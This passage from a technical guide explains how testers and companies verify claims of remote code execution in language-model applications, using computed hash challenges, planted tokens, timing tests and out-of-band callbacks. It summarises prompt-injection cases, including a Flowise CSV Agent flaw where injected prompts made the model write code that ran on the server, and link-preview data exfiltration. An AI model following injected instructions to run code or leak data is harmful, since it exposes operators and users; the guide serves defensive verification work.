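An application can run the code correctly and still fail the challenge. One common cause is an invisible line break. On Linux, `echo hello | sha256sum` hashes the word together with the line break that `echo` adds, so the result begins `5891b5b522d5` instead of `2cf24dba5fb0`. The tester should decide before the test which variants to accept and calculate the expected answer for each. Accepting two answers instead of one doubles the chance of a lucky guess, but that chance is still negligible.

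The model may also miscopy the result when it writes its reply. Suppose 11 of the 12 digits are right. Only 181 of the 281 trillion possible answers match the correct one in at least 11 places, so a random guess would be that close about six times in ten trillion. A mistake in the calculation would normally change nearly all the digits, so a copying error is a much more likely explanation than either. The tester should still record a failure and try again with a new string, because if near misses counted, people could dispute how many wrong digits to allow.

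A challenge can fail even when the application can run code. The model may decline to run code, say that it can't, or attempt the calculation itself instead of calling its tool. The application may block Python's hashing library while allowing other code, or display only charts and tables. When an application failed LLMSmith's questions, a person reviewed the failure and checked how the application was meant to work. Without such a review, a failed challenge shows only that the application did not return the correct value.

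### What a correct answer leaves open

When the control run fails and the main test succeeds, the tester can rule out explanation A and conclude that some program calculated the hash. But SHA-256 gives the same result on every computer, so the tester can't tell from the answer where that program ran or who was meant to have access to it.

The program may have run in the tester's own browser (explanation B). Liu and colleagues found two applications that ran model-written code with Pyodide, a version of Python that works inside a web page. Such an application would pass any hash challenge, however many repeated calculations the challenge required, without running the tester's code on the company's server.

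Explanation C, a sandbox provided for running code, fits a correct answer equally well. A data-analysis assistant whose provider offers a Python environment should be able to calculate a hash, so a correct answer may show only that the feature works.

The application may also have a tool that calculates hashes (explanation D). *vex-llm 1.0.0*, a software package for building agents, includes one that takes text and returns its SHA-256 or SHA-512 hash. The tool performs no other input or output, so a user who reaches it can't read a file or start a program, but it would still pass the basic challenge. Repeated hashing would make this explanation unlikely, because the model would have to call the tool 10,000 times. A general Python tool wouldn't need repeated calls.

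### Adding a planted token

A planted token is a random secret that the system's owner places on a machine so that a test can show that machine was reached. Combined with the computed challenge, it ties the answer to a particular place:

1. The owner generates a long random token and stores it where the tester's input should not reach, such as in a file that only the application's server process can read. The owner tells the tester where the token is but not what it is.
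2. The tester generates a fresh random string and asks for the first 12 digits of the SHA-256 hash of that string followed immediately by the token.
3. The owner, who knows both parts, calculates the expected answer and checks the reply.

The fresh string prevents anyone from reusing an old answer, and the token prevents a computer without access to it from calculating a new one. This also protects the owner against a dishonest reporter, who can't calculate the answer on their own computer. The token should have at least 128 random bits. If it were a four-digit number, anyone who saw the reply could recover the token by trying all 10,000 possibilities.

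The owner has to keep the token out of every other place the application can reach, including the model's instructions, any index of searchable documents and any folder that the sandbox shares with the host. If the owner adds the token to a template used to create many servers, every server will contain it, and the token will no longer identify a single machine.

Even this version can produce a correct answer without RCE if the application has one tool that reads files and another that calculates. The model would fetch the token with the first tool, join it to the tester's string, and pass the result to the second. Both tools would be working as their developers intended. A Python sandbox could do the calculation even without access to the server's files, because the model would supply the token as text. The tester should report this as a file read, not as RCE.

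The owner can check for this combination by looking for the token in the record of tool calls and results, because the token has to pass through the model on its way from one tool to the other. Code running on the server can read the token, hash it and return only the 12 digits, but it can also print the token, so finding the token in the record doesn't rule out code execution. A more direct check is to remove the file-reading tool and repeat the challenge with a new string and a new token. If the answer is still correct, the application did not need that tool to produce it.

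The owner can also keep the token only in the running application's memory, where an ordinary file-reading tool can't reach it. This works well when the suspected sink is `eval()` or a similar function that runs code inside the application's own process. But if the sink starts a shell command, the test would miss real RCE, because the command runs as a separate process and normally can't read the application's memory. The owner should therefore choose the token's location to suit the suspected sink.

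## Testing whether a requested delay happens

In one test of the false report about an AI assistant, Kang asked the assistant to run `sleep(20)`, which waits 20 seconds and then finishes. The reply came in five or six seconds, the assistant's usual time, according to Kang's account in Cyber Defense Magazine. The command therefore had not run. A model that can write convincing output for `id` can also write "I waited 20 seconds", but the tester can check that claim by timing the reply.

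One fast reply is strong evidence that the requested delay didn't happen, because an application that runs a 20-second command and waits for the result can't reply in six seconds. One slow reply is much weaker evidence that the delay did happen, because a hosted model can be slow for unrelated reasons. For *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025) sent the same story-writing request to several models every hour for five days, with the same limit on reply length. The fastest reply from Llama-3.1-405B, hosted by Together AI, took 6.5 seconds and the slowest took almost 450. A tester who requested a 20-second pause while the model was slow could easily have mistaken an ordinary delay for evidence that the command ran.

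Response times vary much more on some services than on others. In the same study, the standard deviation was about 4% of the average for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 135% for Llama-3.1-70B. These are old models, but *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast among companies that host open-weight models. Fewer than 0.3% of responses were slow at some companies, compared with nearly 5% at others. Li's team did not publish its threshold for "slow", so a tester can't use those rates to judge a particular delay and has to measure the application's normal response times first.

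### How web security testers use delays

Testers of ordinary websites have long used delays to find flaws that produce no visible output. *How To*, a guide by johnk from the bug bounty company HackerOne, describes a small script that normally takes about 3.2 seconds but takes 8.2 with an injected five-second sleep. The guide advises repeating the test with different numbers of seconds, because the internet can also add delays. CISA's *Practical SQLi Identification*, US government guidance on database injection, also describes comparing normal requests with "variously timed" injected ones.

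Automatic scanners make mistakes when they rely on too few measurements. ZAP's *Active Scan Rules* describes a check in an open-source scanner that sends a sleep command and compares the response time with a lower limit. A user who received an alert from this kind of check repeated the request by hand with a longer sleep, and the response time didn't change. Bennetts (2021) replied for the project in *Remote OS Command Injection* that the alert sounded like a false positive, and that ZAP's traffic can slow the system it tests. Detectify's *Blind SQL injections* acknowledges that the company's scanner can also be wrong when chance delays fall on "the right requests".

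Nuclei, a scanner from ProjectDiscovery, uses a stricter method adapted from ZAP. According to ProjectDiscovery's *Fuzzing Overview*, it first requests a five-second delay and stops if the response takes less than five seconds. Otherwise it requests delays of 5, 1, 5 and 1 seconds and fits a straight line to the response times. The slope is the number of seconds the response time rises for each extra second requested. By default, Nuclei accepts a slope within 0.30 of 1 and a correlation within 0.15 of 1.

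This test suits a web page that normally loads in a fraction of a second. But Kang's assistant usually took five or six seconds anyway, so it would often have passed the first step without running anything. Four further requests are also too few for a service whose response times vary widely at random. Chance alone would make both five-second requests slower than both one-second requests one time in six, although the limits on slope and correlation would reject some of those cases.

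### A test with four delays

A better test for a language-model application uses more delays and more runs:

1. The tester writes a request to pause for a stated number of seconds and then reply with the single word "done". Only the number changes between runs.
2. The tester prepares three runs each for delays of 0, 5, 10 and 15 seconds, and shuffles all twelve into a random order.
3. The tester sends each request in a new conversation, waits for the whole reply before sending the next, and records the time from sending the request to receiving the last character.
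4. The tester plots response time against requested delay and fits a straight line.

A slope near 1 suggests that the requested pause happened, and a slope near 0 suggests that it didn't. The random order matters because demand changes during the day, and *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) explains that higher demand typically makes responses slower. In the traffic that Li and colleagues studied, requests were fewest between 6 and 8 a.m. and peaked between 3 and 4 p.m. If a tester sent all the 15-second requests last, growing demand could produce a slope without any pause. Completing all the runs within a short period also reduces this risk.

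The following timings are invented. Application X runs the command and application Y does not.

| Requested delay | X: response times | X: average | Y: response times | Y: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 6.1, 9.4, 7.0 s | 7.5 s | 6.8, 12.6, 7.3 s | 8.9 s |
| 5 s | 11.8, 13.9, 12.1 s | 12.6 s | 7.9, 6.2, 9.3 s | 7.8 s |
| 10 s | 17.2, 16.3, 20.5 s | 18.0 s | 8.2, 21.7, 6.4 s | 12.1 s |
| 15 s | 22.9, 21.4, 23.8 s | 22.7 s | 7.9, 9.8, 6.6 s | 8.1 s |

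The slope is 1.02 for X and 0.04 for Y. One of Y's replies to a 10-second request took 21.7 seconds, which on its own would have looked like code execution, but the other eleven runs show that it was an outlier.

Twelve runs can be too few when ordinary response times vary widely. A reply that is 15 seconds late for an unrelated reason raises the slope by 0.3 in a 15-second run and lowers it by 0.3 in a zero-second run. The slope's standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is the standard deviation of the ordinary response times divided by about 19. When Bian and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in September 2025, its response times had a standard deviation of about 2.4 seconds, which would give a standard error of 0.13. With a standard deviation of 10 seconds, the standard error would be about 0.5, and the test could not reliably distinguish a slope of 0 from a slope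 of 1.

Doubling every delay halves the standard error. Achieving the same reduction without changing the delays would take four times as many runs. An owner checking a report may also be able to pay for more consistent response times. In the same test, OpenAI's more expensive priority tier cut GPT-4o's average response time from 9.4 to 5.1 seconds and the standard deviation to about 0.8 seconds.

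### Five delayed runs against five control runs

A simpler design compares five delayed runs with five control runs, which leave out the request to execute anything. The tester again shuffles the order. If the request to pause has no effect on timing, any five of the ten runs are equally likely to be the slowest five. There are 10! / (5! × 5!) = 252 ways to choose five runs from ten, and only one is the set of delayed runs. Chance alone would therefore make every delayed run slower than every control run 1 time in 252, or about 0.4% of the time.

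That is good evidence about one application, but a scanner that ran the same test on 252 applications that execute nothing would raise one false alarm on average. The figure is also not the probability that the reporter's claim is false, which depends on the other evidence as well.

A single long queue can weaken the result. Suppose one control run is the slowest of the ten and the other four are the fastest. Under the standard rank-sum test, 19 of the 252 possible arrangements separate the groups at least that well, so the probability of such a result by chance rises to 7.5%. The tester should then repeat the whole set, because dropping the slow control run would make the 1 in 252 figure meaningless.

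The calculation uses only the order of the runs, so it would count five delayed runs that were each just half a second slower than the controls. The tester also has to check that the difference is close to the requested delay. Starting a sandbox takes time even if the command inside it is trivial. In the coding tasks that *AgentCgroup* (2026) examined, starting the container and the agent took 31% to 48% of the total time. A control run that executes nothing may avoid some of this startup time. The zero-second runs in the four-delay test include it, so they are a better baseline for measuring the pause.

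### Slow replies when no command ran

On a busy service, a request may have to wait in a queue. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf*, load-tested eight agent applications and found that queuing took up to 69% of the response time under heavy overload. Even below the system's limit, the slowest 5% of requests to one application took at least 6.6 times as long as the median. The main cause of these very slow responses was agents that made no progress and kept calling the model and their tools, rather than queuing. The number of model calls also varied by about 13 when a coding agent that averaged 17 per request received the same request again.

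Reasoning can add more time than the requested pause. In *FinRetrieval* (2026), which tested models on looking up financial data, turning on reasoning raised an OpenAI model's median response time from 9.9 to 31.2 seconds. Tool calls can also cause delays. In the tests in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026), they took 13% to 48% of the total time, and a few lasted far longer than the rest. A slow web search could therefore be mistaken for a successful sleep command.

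Shuffling and repetition help with these causes when they occur at random. They don't help if the requested number itself changes how the model behaves. For example, a model pretending to wait might write one line for each second, so a request for 15 seconds would produce a longer reply than a request for 5. Bian and colleagues found that response time tends to rise with the length of the reply. Asking for a one-word reply reduces this problem, but the model may still reason for longer when it sees a larger number. The tester can check for this by sending control requests that contain the same numbers but don't ask for a pause.

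If an application streams the reply, displaying it piece by piece, a tester who times only the first word can miss the delay. The model may write "Running that now" after one second and then stop while the command runs. It is better to record when each piece arrives. A pause mid-reply of about the requested 5, 10 or 15 seconds is clearer evidence than the total time because it excludes any queue before the first word.

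Some agents have a legitimate waiting tool, for example to let a web page finish loading. Such a tool would produce a slope of 1 without running any of the tester's code (explanation D). The owner can check for this by removing the tool and repeating the test. Code running in a provided sandbox or in the tester's browser would also pass, as it would with a computed challenge. In the browser case, the network log should show the model's code arriving before the pause begins. A good timing result therefore rules out explanation A only if the tester has dealt with the other causes of delay, and it doesn't show which machine waited.

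### Commands that run without the expected delay

Many tools have a time limit, which can flatten the line even when the command runs. If an application stops every command after eight seconds, requested delays of 0, 5, 10 and 15 seconds add 0, 5, 8 and 8 seconds to the response. The slope is then 0.54, which Nuclei would reject under its default settings. The plot shows the cause clearly, because the response times rise and then level off. The tester can repeat the test with delays below the limit. If the application automatically retries commands that time out, the slope may instead be well above 1.

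An application may also start the command as a background job and reply without waiting for it. The slope would then be near 0 no matter how many runs the tester made, so the tester would need a callback or the application's own records.

Cached responses can also hide a delay. Invicti's *Cache bypass techniques for time based SQL injection* describes a server that delays the first response by five seconds, after which a cache answers identical requests immediately. Adding a new random string to each request usually prevents this, as long as the strings are all the same length.

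The model may refuse some requests or shorten a 15-second sleep. If it complies only some of the time, the results for each delay may form two groups, one near the normal response time and one later by the requested number of seconds. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) points out that two groups can also appear when a service switches between models. In that case, the gap between the groups should stay about the same at every requested delay, whereas it grows with the delay if the sleep commands sometimes run. A single fast reply, like the one Kang received, therefore shows only that the command did not delay that reply.

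### Why the verifier has to run the test

Kang warns companies not to rely on a reporter's own sleep test, because the reporter can add an artificial delay in the network. For example, a program on the reporter's computer could hold each reply for 20 seconds before passing it to the browser, so an unedited video would show a 20-second wait. Repeating the test with different delays would not expose this, because the program could read each requested delay and match it, producing a slope of exactly 1.

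The verifier should send the requests from their own computer and internet connection, using a new test account. The account should be new because the reporter could have connected their own account to a tool that simply waits. The verifier should also keep the delays short and send one request at a time, since a sleeping command may occupy part of a live service. The twelve-run test adds only 90 seconds of waiting in total.

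## Out-of-band callbacks to a server the tester controls

A timing test can miss a command that runs in the background, because the command may not delay the chatbot's reply. But the command may still be able to contact another computer. In a callback test, the tester asks the application to run code that contacts a server the tester controls, then reads that server's log. Testers call this evidence "out of band" because it arrives outside the chat.

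A model can write "I contacted your server" when nothing has happened, but the server's log will show a request only if some program sent one. The tester still has to work out which program sent it, because many programs automatically contact addresses that appear in messages.

### From a unique address to a log entry

Computers on the internet find one another by numerical addresses, and the domain name system (DNS) translates names such as `shop.example` into those numbers. A basic callback test uses this translation as well as the web request that follows it:

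1. The tester creates an address that nobody has used before, such as `t41.callback.example`. In a real test, a long random identifier takes the place of `t41`.
2. The tester asks the application to run code that requests a page from that address.
3. If the code runs, its machine asks a DNS server for the matching number. The DNS server has never seen the name, so it passes the question to the server responsible for `callback.example`, which the tester runs. That produces the first log entry.
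4. The machine connects to the number it received and requests the page over HTTP, the protocol of the web. That produces the second log entry.

The identifier shows which test caused the entries. Each run needs a new identifier, partly because DNS servers cache recent answers. A second lookup of the same name might never reach the tester's server.

### Burp Collaborator and Interactsh

PortSwigger, which makes the Burp Suite toolkit for testing websites, added a callback service called Burp Collaborator in 2015. Stuttard (2015) explained in *Introducing Burp Collaborator* that the service could reveal injected code that changed neither the content nor the timing of an application's response. A DNS lookup is enough to reveal such code. Burp puts a one-time random identifier in every test address, so it can trace a late callback to the request that caused it.

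Interactsh is an open-source equivalent from ProjectDiscovery, the maker of Nuclei. The tester runs a client program that generates addresses and collects the results, while a separate server records the requests. Each address begins by default with a 20-character identifier and a 13-character one-time value, according to ProjectDiscovery's *Interactsh Server*. Both tools record DNS lookups, web requests and email connections.

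Both companies offer free use of a shared public server with their tools, which is enough for many tests. But firewalls start blocking callback domains once they become well known, which makes working tests look like failures. PortSwigger's *Collaborator settings* says the company periodically adds new domains for this reason. Public servers can also go down, and a network without internet access can't reach them.

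Privacy is a weaker reason to run a private server. Stuttard points out that the public server never receives the request sent to the tested application, so its operator usually can't tell what the flaw is. Ice3man writes in *Interactsh* that the tool encrypts the records it holds and the tester's own software decrypts them. Even so, the operator of a public server receives requests from a client's network, and some clients won't accept that.

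A company checking someone else's bug report has good reason to use its own server, because a reporter who controls the callback server can fake a callback by adding an entry to its log or visiting the address from another computer.

A private server needs its own domain, and the tester has to register the server as that domain's authoritative DNS server. PortSwigger's *Deploying a private Burp Collaborator server* also describes a simpler setup that uses only an IP address. That setup can record web requests but not DNS lookups, which are sometimes the only sign that code ran.

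### Callbacks without code execution

The most common mistake is treating any callback as proof of RCE. PortSwigger's *External service interaction (DNS)* warns that making an application contact an outside server "does not constitute a vulnerability in its own right" and may be intended behavior.

A chatbot with a browsing tool can send a callback without running the tester's code. Invicti's *When your AI chatbot does more than chat* describes a test chatbot with four tools: a calculator, a Python executor, a web browser and a Slack notifier. Invicti's scanner made the chatbot contact the company's callback service and correctly reported server-side request forgery. Because the chatbot would also run Python for anyone who asked, a less careful tester could have mistaken the callback for proof that Python had run. A request from the browsing tool falls under explanation D, in which another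 tool caused the effect.

The chat software can contact an address even if the application has no browsing tool. Slack, Telegram and similar apps preview links in messages, and PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains that fetching a preview makes the same kind of network request as clicking the link. The model only has to write the address in its reply. A tester can also cause a false callback by pasting the test address into a message to a colleague.

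If the reply contains an image, the tester's own browser may load it from the callback server. This is closest to explanation B, although loading an image doesn't require a script. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that such requests can happen without the user noticing.

Security equipment can also look up an address before the application has done anything with it. *Introducing CoWitness* (Sullivan, 2023) reports, from experience testing web applications, that DNS callbacks most often come from intrusion prevention systems, load balancers and similar devices in front of the application. PortSwigger suggests checking whether the callback follows one function or every request. If every request causes one, a firewall or a system that analyses the server's logs may be responsible.

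Sometimes the tester's own software makes the request. *When “Vulnerable” Isn’t Vulnerable* (2026) describes a false positive, found in November 2025, in which a Nuclei check reported a callback that Nuclei itself had caused by looking up the test address. ProjectDiscovery fixed the check. *External service interaction (DNS) false positives* (Chris, 2017) describes a Burp user's complaint about a huge number of false positives after every pentest. All the lookups had come from the user's own machine.

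### An address that only running code can complete

The remedy is to leave part of the address out of the message. The code has to calculate the missing part from a fresh random string, as in a computed challenge:

1. The tester generates a random string and a new test address, such as `t43.callback.example`.
2. The tester asks the application to run a program that hashes the string 10,000 times, puts the first 12 digits of the result in front of the test address, and requests a page from the full address.
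3. The tester calculates the same 12 digits on a separate computer. Suppose they are `7d1f0a93c26e`.
4. The test succeeds only if the callback server records a request for `7d1f0a93c26e.t43.callback.example`.

A link preview or firewall that reads the tester's message can contact `t43.callback.example`, but it doesn't have the missing digits. The model can easily join pieces of text into a link, as PromptArmor's attack shows, so the repeated hashing is needed to keep the model from working out the digits in its text output.

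The computed digits belong in the hostname, not the URL path, because a DNS lookup reveals only the hostname. If the digits were in the path and a firewall blocked the web request, the log would show a lookup but no proof of the calculation. Each dot-separated part of a hostname can have at most 63 characters, so a full SHA-256 hash of 64 hexadecimal digits is one character too long to fit in one part. Some DNS servers deliberately mix capital and small letters in the names they look up, so the tester should ignore case when comparing digits.

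Callbacks over HTTPS can fail if the server's certificate doesn't cover the hostname. A certificate for `*.callback.example` covers `t43.callback.example` but not a name with another part in front, such as `a.t43.callback.example`. A program that checks certificates would drop the connection before requesting the page. The tester can avoid this by using plain HTTP or a certificate that covers the longer name.

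The correct digits show that some program calculated them, but a different program may have sent the request. For example, a sandbox without internet access could calculate the address and return it to the model. The model might then write it in the reply, and a link preview would fetch it. To avoid this, the tester can ask for a program that prints nothing and a reply of only "done", then check that the full address doesn't appear in the reply.

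The model could still pass the address to a browsing tool without the tester seeing it. As with a planted token, the owner can check for this by searching the record of tool calls for the full address or by repeating the test without the browsing tool. Even without that tool, code run in a sandbox that is provided for users and has internet access would produce the same callback (explanation C).

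### Control runs that only mention an address

A control run tests whether anything contacts an address just because it appears in the chat. The tester sends a complete new address that starts with 12 random hex digits, such as `0b7e52d4a918.t44.callback.example`, and asks the model to reply with "done". No code should run, so if a callback arrives, some other part of the system fetches addresses from messages.

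In a second control, the tester asks the model to repeat another new address in its reply, because link previews and browsers may fetch only addresses that the model writes. Both controls should use the same application, account, chat window and waiting time for a callback as the main test.

The two controls can give different results. OpenAI says its agents automatically load only web addresses that an independent index has already found on the public web. For any other address, the system tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. But according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, ChatGPT appears to treat an address that the user typed as safe for that conversation. ChatGPT might therefore load the address in the first control but not one that the model put together itself.

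### Reading a callback log

The following invented log is from a test of an assistant that a company's employees use through Slack. The tester sent the message at 14:02:03, and the expected digits were `7d1f0a93c26e`.

| Time | Source address | Request type | Name requested | Client name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:05 | 198.51.100.7 | DNS | `t43.callback.example` | none |
| 14:02:05 | 203.0.113.20 | HTTP | `t43.callback.example` | Slackbot |
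| 14:02:16 | 198.51.100.53 | DNS | `7d1f0a93c26e.t43.callback.example` | none |
| 14:02:16 | 192.0.2.80 | HTTP | `7d1f0a93c26e.t43.callback.example` | Python-urllib/3.12 |

The requested name is the strongest evidence. The first two entries contain only the part of the address that was in the message, and Slack's link preview explains them. The last two contain the correct digits, so a program must have calculated them.

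Timestamps help match entries with one another and with the application's logs if the clocks agree. Here the second lookup and the second web request arrived in the same second, so one program probably caused both. Timing alone is weak evidence that the test caused a callback, because scanners and crawlers can contact a server at any time.

The source address of a DNS entry usually belongs to a DNS server acting for the machine that made the lookup. Marc (2021), in *How can I be sure about "External service interaction (DNS)" issue*, asked PortSwigger whether a lookup that seemed to come from Google was a false positive. A support agent replied that a lookup can come from other DNS servers, depending on how requests are forwarded. The source address of a web request is more useful, although it may belong to a gateway that many machines share. The tester should first compare it with their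 own public address, since a match suggests that their browser or scanner sent the request.

The request type shows how far the contact went. A DNS entry shows that something looked up the name, and PortSwigger notes that some systems do this even when they are not going to connect. An HTTP entry shows that something connected and records which page it requested, which Sullivan uses to spot false positives. In one test, the application requested `/scripts/gateway.php`, a path Sullivan had not supplied, so it must have come from the application's own code.

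The user agent is a label that a program sends with a web request to identify itself. OpenAI uses `ChatGPT-User` for pages visited on a user's behalf, `OAI-SearchBot` for search, and `GPTBot` for collecting possible training data. It publishes the IP addresses each one uses, so a tester can check whether a request with one of these labels really came from OpenAI. Cloudflare's *Bot reference* lists similar labels for other companies, including `Claude-User` and `Perplexity-User`.

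A program can send any User-Agent label. `Python-urllib/3.12` is the default for one of Python's standard web libraries, so it could come from a short script that the model wrote or, just as easily, from a browsing tool written in Python. Without the computed digits, the label would be poor evidence of code execution.

### Why a ping is easier to fake

Bug reporters sometimes offer a ping, a short message that asks another computer to answer, as proof that a command ran. As Kang warned, the reporter can forge the ping's source address, which the sender writes into the message. A reporter could send a ping from a home computer with the company's address on it, as long as no network along the way rejected it. The reply would go to the company instead of the home computer, but the ping would already be in the log. Ordinary DNS lookups can be forged the same way because they also consist of a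 single message.

An ordinary HTTP request is harder to forge because, before requesting a page, the client has to acknowledge a random 32-bit number that the server sends to the client's stated address. A forger who gave someone else's address wouldn't receive the number and would have about one chance in 4.3 billion of guessing it.

A completed connection shows that the client could receive traffic at the recorded address, unless someone was intercepting the traffic. It doesn't show that the client was running the tester's code, because a reporter could also get a connection from the company's network by giving the server's address to the chatbot's browsing tool.

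The log must also take the source address from the connection itself. If the callback server is behind a reverse proxy, Interactsh can read the original address from an HTTP header. A client can forge that header, so the proxy has to overwrite any value the client sent.

### When no callback arrives

The lack of a callback doesn't show that the code failed to run, because many systems restrict outgoing traffic. Stuttard wrote in 2015 that servers could almost always make outgoing DNS lookups because they need DNS to function. That assumption is less reliable for the sandboxes where language models now run code.

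Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a code interpreter for AI agents. AWS's *Resource management* describes a sandbox mode with limited access to AWS services, a public mode with internet access, and a mode that connects the interpreter to the customer's private network. In April 2026, Gebala ran Python in all three modes and tested whether it could look up and connect to outside websites (*AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, 2026). Gebala's private network had no route to the internet. The last column shows what a callback server outside AWS would have recorded.

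| Network setting | Outside DNS lookup | Outside connection | Expected callback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Worked | Worked | DNS and HTTP |
| Private network | Worked | Timed out | DNS only |
| Private network with a DNS filter | Failed | Failed | None |
| Sandbox | Failed | Failed | None |

The code ran in all four cases, but a tester relying on web requests would have detected it in only one. As in the private network case, a DNS callback containing the correct computed digits is good evidence that code ran, even if no connection follows.

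Callbacks can also arrive late, for example if an application stores a task and runs it overnight. Stuttard describes a tester who reopens a project the day after a test and finds new callbacks. Interactsh keeps its records for 30 days by default, and ProjectDiscovery's *Running Interactsh interactsh-client* explains how to save and resume a session. A tester who closes the client without saving the session may lose the only evidence.

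A late callback may have a different cause from an immediate one. PortSwigger's *Typical uses for Burp Collaborator* gives the example of a stored script that runs only when an administrator views the page, causing the administrator's browser to contact the callback server. This is cross-site scripting, even though the request may come from inside the company's network.

If the tester's callback doesn't arrive, the owner can narrow down the cause by sending a request to a new callback address from the environment where the tester's code would run. If that request doesn't arrive either, the problem is in the network or the callback server, and the test needs a server that the environment can reach, perhaps inside the company's own network. If the owner's request does arrive, a blocked network is an unlikely explanation. The model may have refused to run the program, the program may have contained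 a mistake, or the application may have no way to run code.

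## Which machine ran the code, and whether it was allowed to

A computed challenge or a callback can show that a program ran. The tester then has to find out where it ran and whether they were allowed to run code there. The code may have run in the tester's browser, in a sandbox belonging to the model's provider, in a container the application's developer set aside for such jobs, or on the server that runs the application. With a coding agent, which writes and runs software for its user, it may have run on the tester's computer.

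### Evidence for each location

The table shows what a tester would typically see in each place, although an unusual setup can differ on any point.

| Where the code ran | System identifiers | Callback source | A file the code writes | Planted token the code can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester's browser | Python gives its platform as `emscripten` | Tester's own address | Usually gone when the page reloads | None on any server |
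| Model provider's sandbox | Generic user name, provider's system version | Provider's address, or no callback | Gone when the session ends | None on the application's machines |
| Application's container | A machine name the developer can look up | Developer's address, or no callback | Lasts until the developer replaces the container | One in the container but not on its host |
| Application's server | The account that runs the application | Developer's address | Usually remains | One on the server |
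| User's own computer | The user's own machine and account names | User's own address | Remains on the user's disk | One on the user's disk |

If a callback comes from the tester's own IP address, either a browser or a coding agent on the tester's computer could have sent it. A developer's container and server often share one outgoing IP address, so the callback log may not show which of them sent the callback either.

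The browser is the easiest location to check. Once the page has loaded and the model's code has appeared, the tester can disconnect from the internet and rerun it. Code that runs in the browser will usually still work, but code that runs on a remote machine will fail.

To test persistence, the tester has the code write a harmless file with a random name and random contents, then asks for the contents in a new conversation. The tester should first switch off any memory feature, because the model could otherwise repeat the contents from the earlier conversation. If a second test account can read the file, the two accounts share a file system. One customer might then be able to read another's files, which is worth reporting as a separate finding. A missing file is only weak evidence against persistence, because the new conversation may have reached a different server. The tester should delete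 the file afterwards.

An owner who helps with the test can plant a different token on each machine, so that the token used in a correct answer identifies the one that ran the code.

The product's name alone doesn't identify which machine ran the code. Claude Code normally runs commands on the user's own computer, but Anthropic also offers a web version that runs each session in an isolated virtual machine managed by the company, with limited network access by default. A command that deletes every file in its folder would delete a temporary copy in the web version, but could delete the original files when run on the user's computer.

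### Pyodide in a browser and on a server

Pyodide, the version of Python compiled for web browsers, can be safe or dangerous depending on where it runs. In the two applications where Liu and colleagues found it, the code ran only in the user's browser.

Developers can also run Pyodide on a server, using Node.js, which executes JavaScript outside a browser. Flowise, a drag-and-drop tool for building language-model applications, did this in its CSV Agent, which has a model write Python to answer questions about a table. According to the vendor's advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026), a prompt injection could make the model write a malicious script that got past a filter and ran in "an unsandboxed pyodide environment".

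The discoverer's advisory supports the claim that the code ran on the server. *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), from Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which reports security flaws to vendors, states that an attacker could run code as the service account without logging in. The Flowise server runs under that account, so the code was not confined to a visitor's browser. The advisory doesn't mention Pyodide and attributes the flaw to untrusted data in the model's prompt.

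INCIBE's *CVE-2026-69264*, an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, describes a related Flowise flaw and explains why it matters where the code runs. By default, Pyodide lets Python code call JavaScript. A browser restricts what that JavaScript can do, but in Node.js it can read the server's files and start other programs.

Python gives its platform as `emscripten` in both settings, so a tester who relied on system identifiers would have missed the difference. A callback from the server's address or a planted token read from its disk would have revealed it.

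Two ratings class the flaw as critical on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. OSV's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026) lists a score of 9.5, with serious harm possible both to Flowise and to other systems connected to it. BugsToday's *Flowise Turns Prompt Injection Into RCE* (2026) reports that Zero Day Initiative scored the flaw 9.8. The two ratings differ on how difficult the attack is.

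Flowise fixed the flaw in version 3.1.3. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-70477* describes the fix as a stricter check that rejects any code that imports other modules. If nothing else changed, the code still runs without containment, as it did in PandasAI. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41264* (2026), published on 21 April, attributes an earlier flaw in the same agent to a lack of proper sandboxing. Zero Day Initiative reported the new flaw to the vendor two days later.

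### OpenAI's rule and its published identifiers

ChatGPT's code interpreter runs Python in a sandbox for any user who asks. OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report security flaws, therefore had to distinguish between ordinary use of the interpreter and RCE. In July 2024, OpenAI excluded code execution inside the interpreter because it was "an intended product feature". The terms also excluded getting the model to "pretend to be a computer and execute code". The first exclusion covers explanation C (a sandbox provided for the purpose), and the second covers explanation A (nothing ran).

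Anyone who believed they had run code outside the sandbox had to include the output of `uname -a`, which prints details of the operating system. OpenAI published sample output from inside the sandbox, with system version 4.4.0 and a date in January 2016. It added that `whoami`, which prints the current user's name, would return `sandbox`.

The sample helped people recognise a harmless result. In *Is this a server leakage?*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes getting ChatGPT to run a system command after it had repeatedly responded that its abilities were limited. The user suspected a leak, then found the bounty rule and posted it.

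But a model can copy a published identifier. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*, reprinted the whole sample. Later models may have learned the line from pages like this, and a model with web search could look it up. A reply may therefore contain the exact line even if no command ran.

Output that differs from OpenAI's sample doesn't prove an escape either. The model may have invented it, or OpenAI may have updated the sandbox. Another company's sandbox may also look different. *How we Rooted Copilot* (Bernard, 2025) examined the Python sandbox in Microsoft's enterprise assistant, where commands ran as the user `ubuntu` and the system version was newer than ChatGPT's. A tester who compared that output with OpenAI's sample could wrongly conclude that the code had escaped.

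Even a genuine match doesn't show that the code ran on OpenAI's machines. For years, gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, gave the same version and date to every program inside it, whichever company was using the sandbox.

OpenAI's requirement was a reasonable way to filter out mistaken reports, because output that matches the sample gives no reason to think the code escaped. But the requirement can't confirm the remaining reports. To confirm them, the company needs an identifier that neither the model nor the reporter could produce unless the code had escaped, such as a token planted outside the sandbox.

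### What other companies accept

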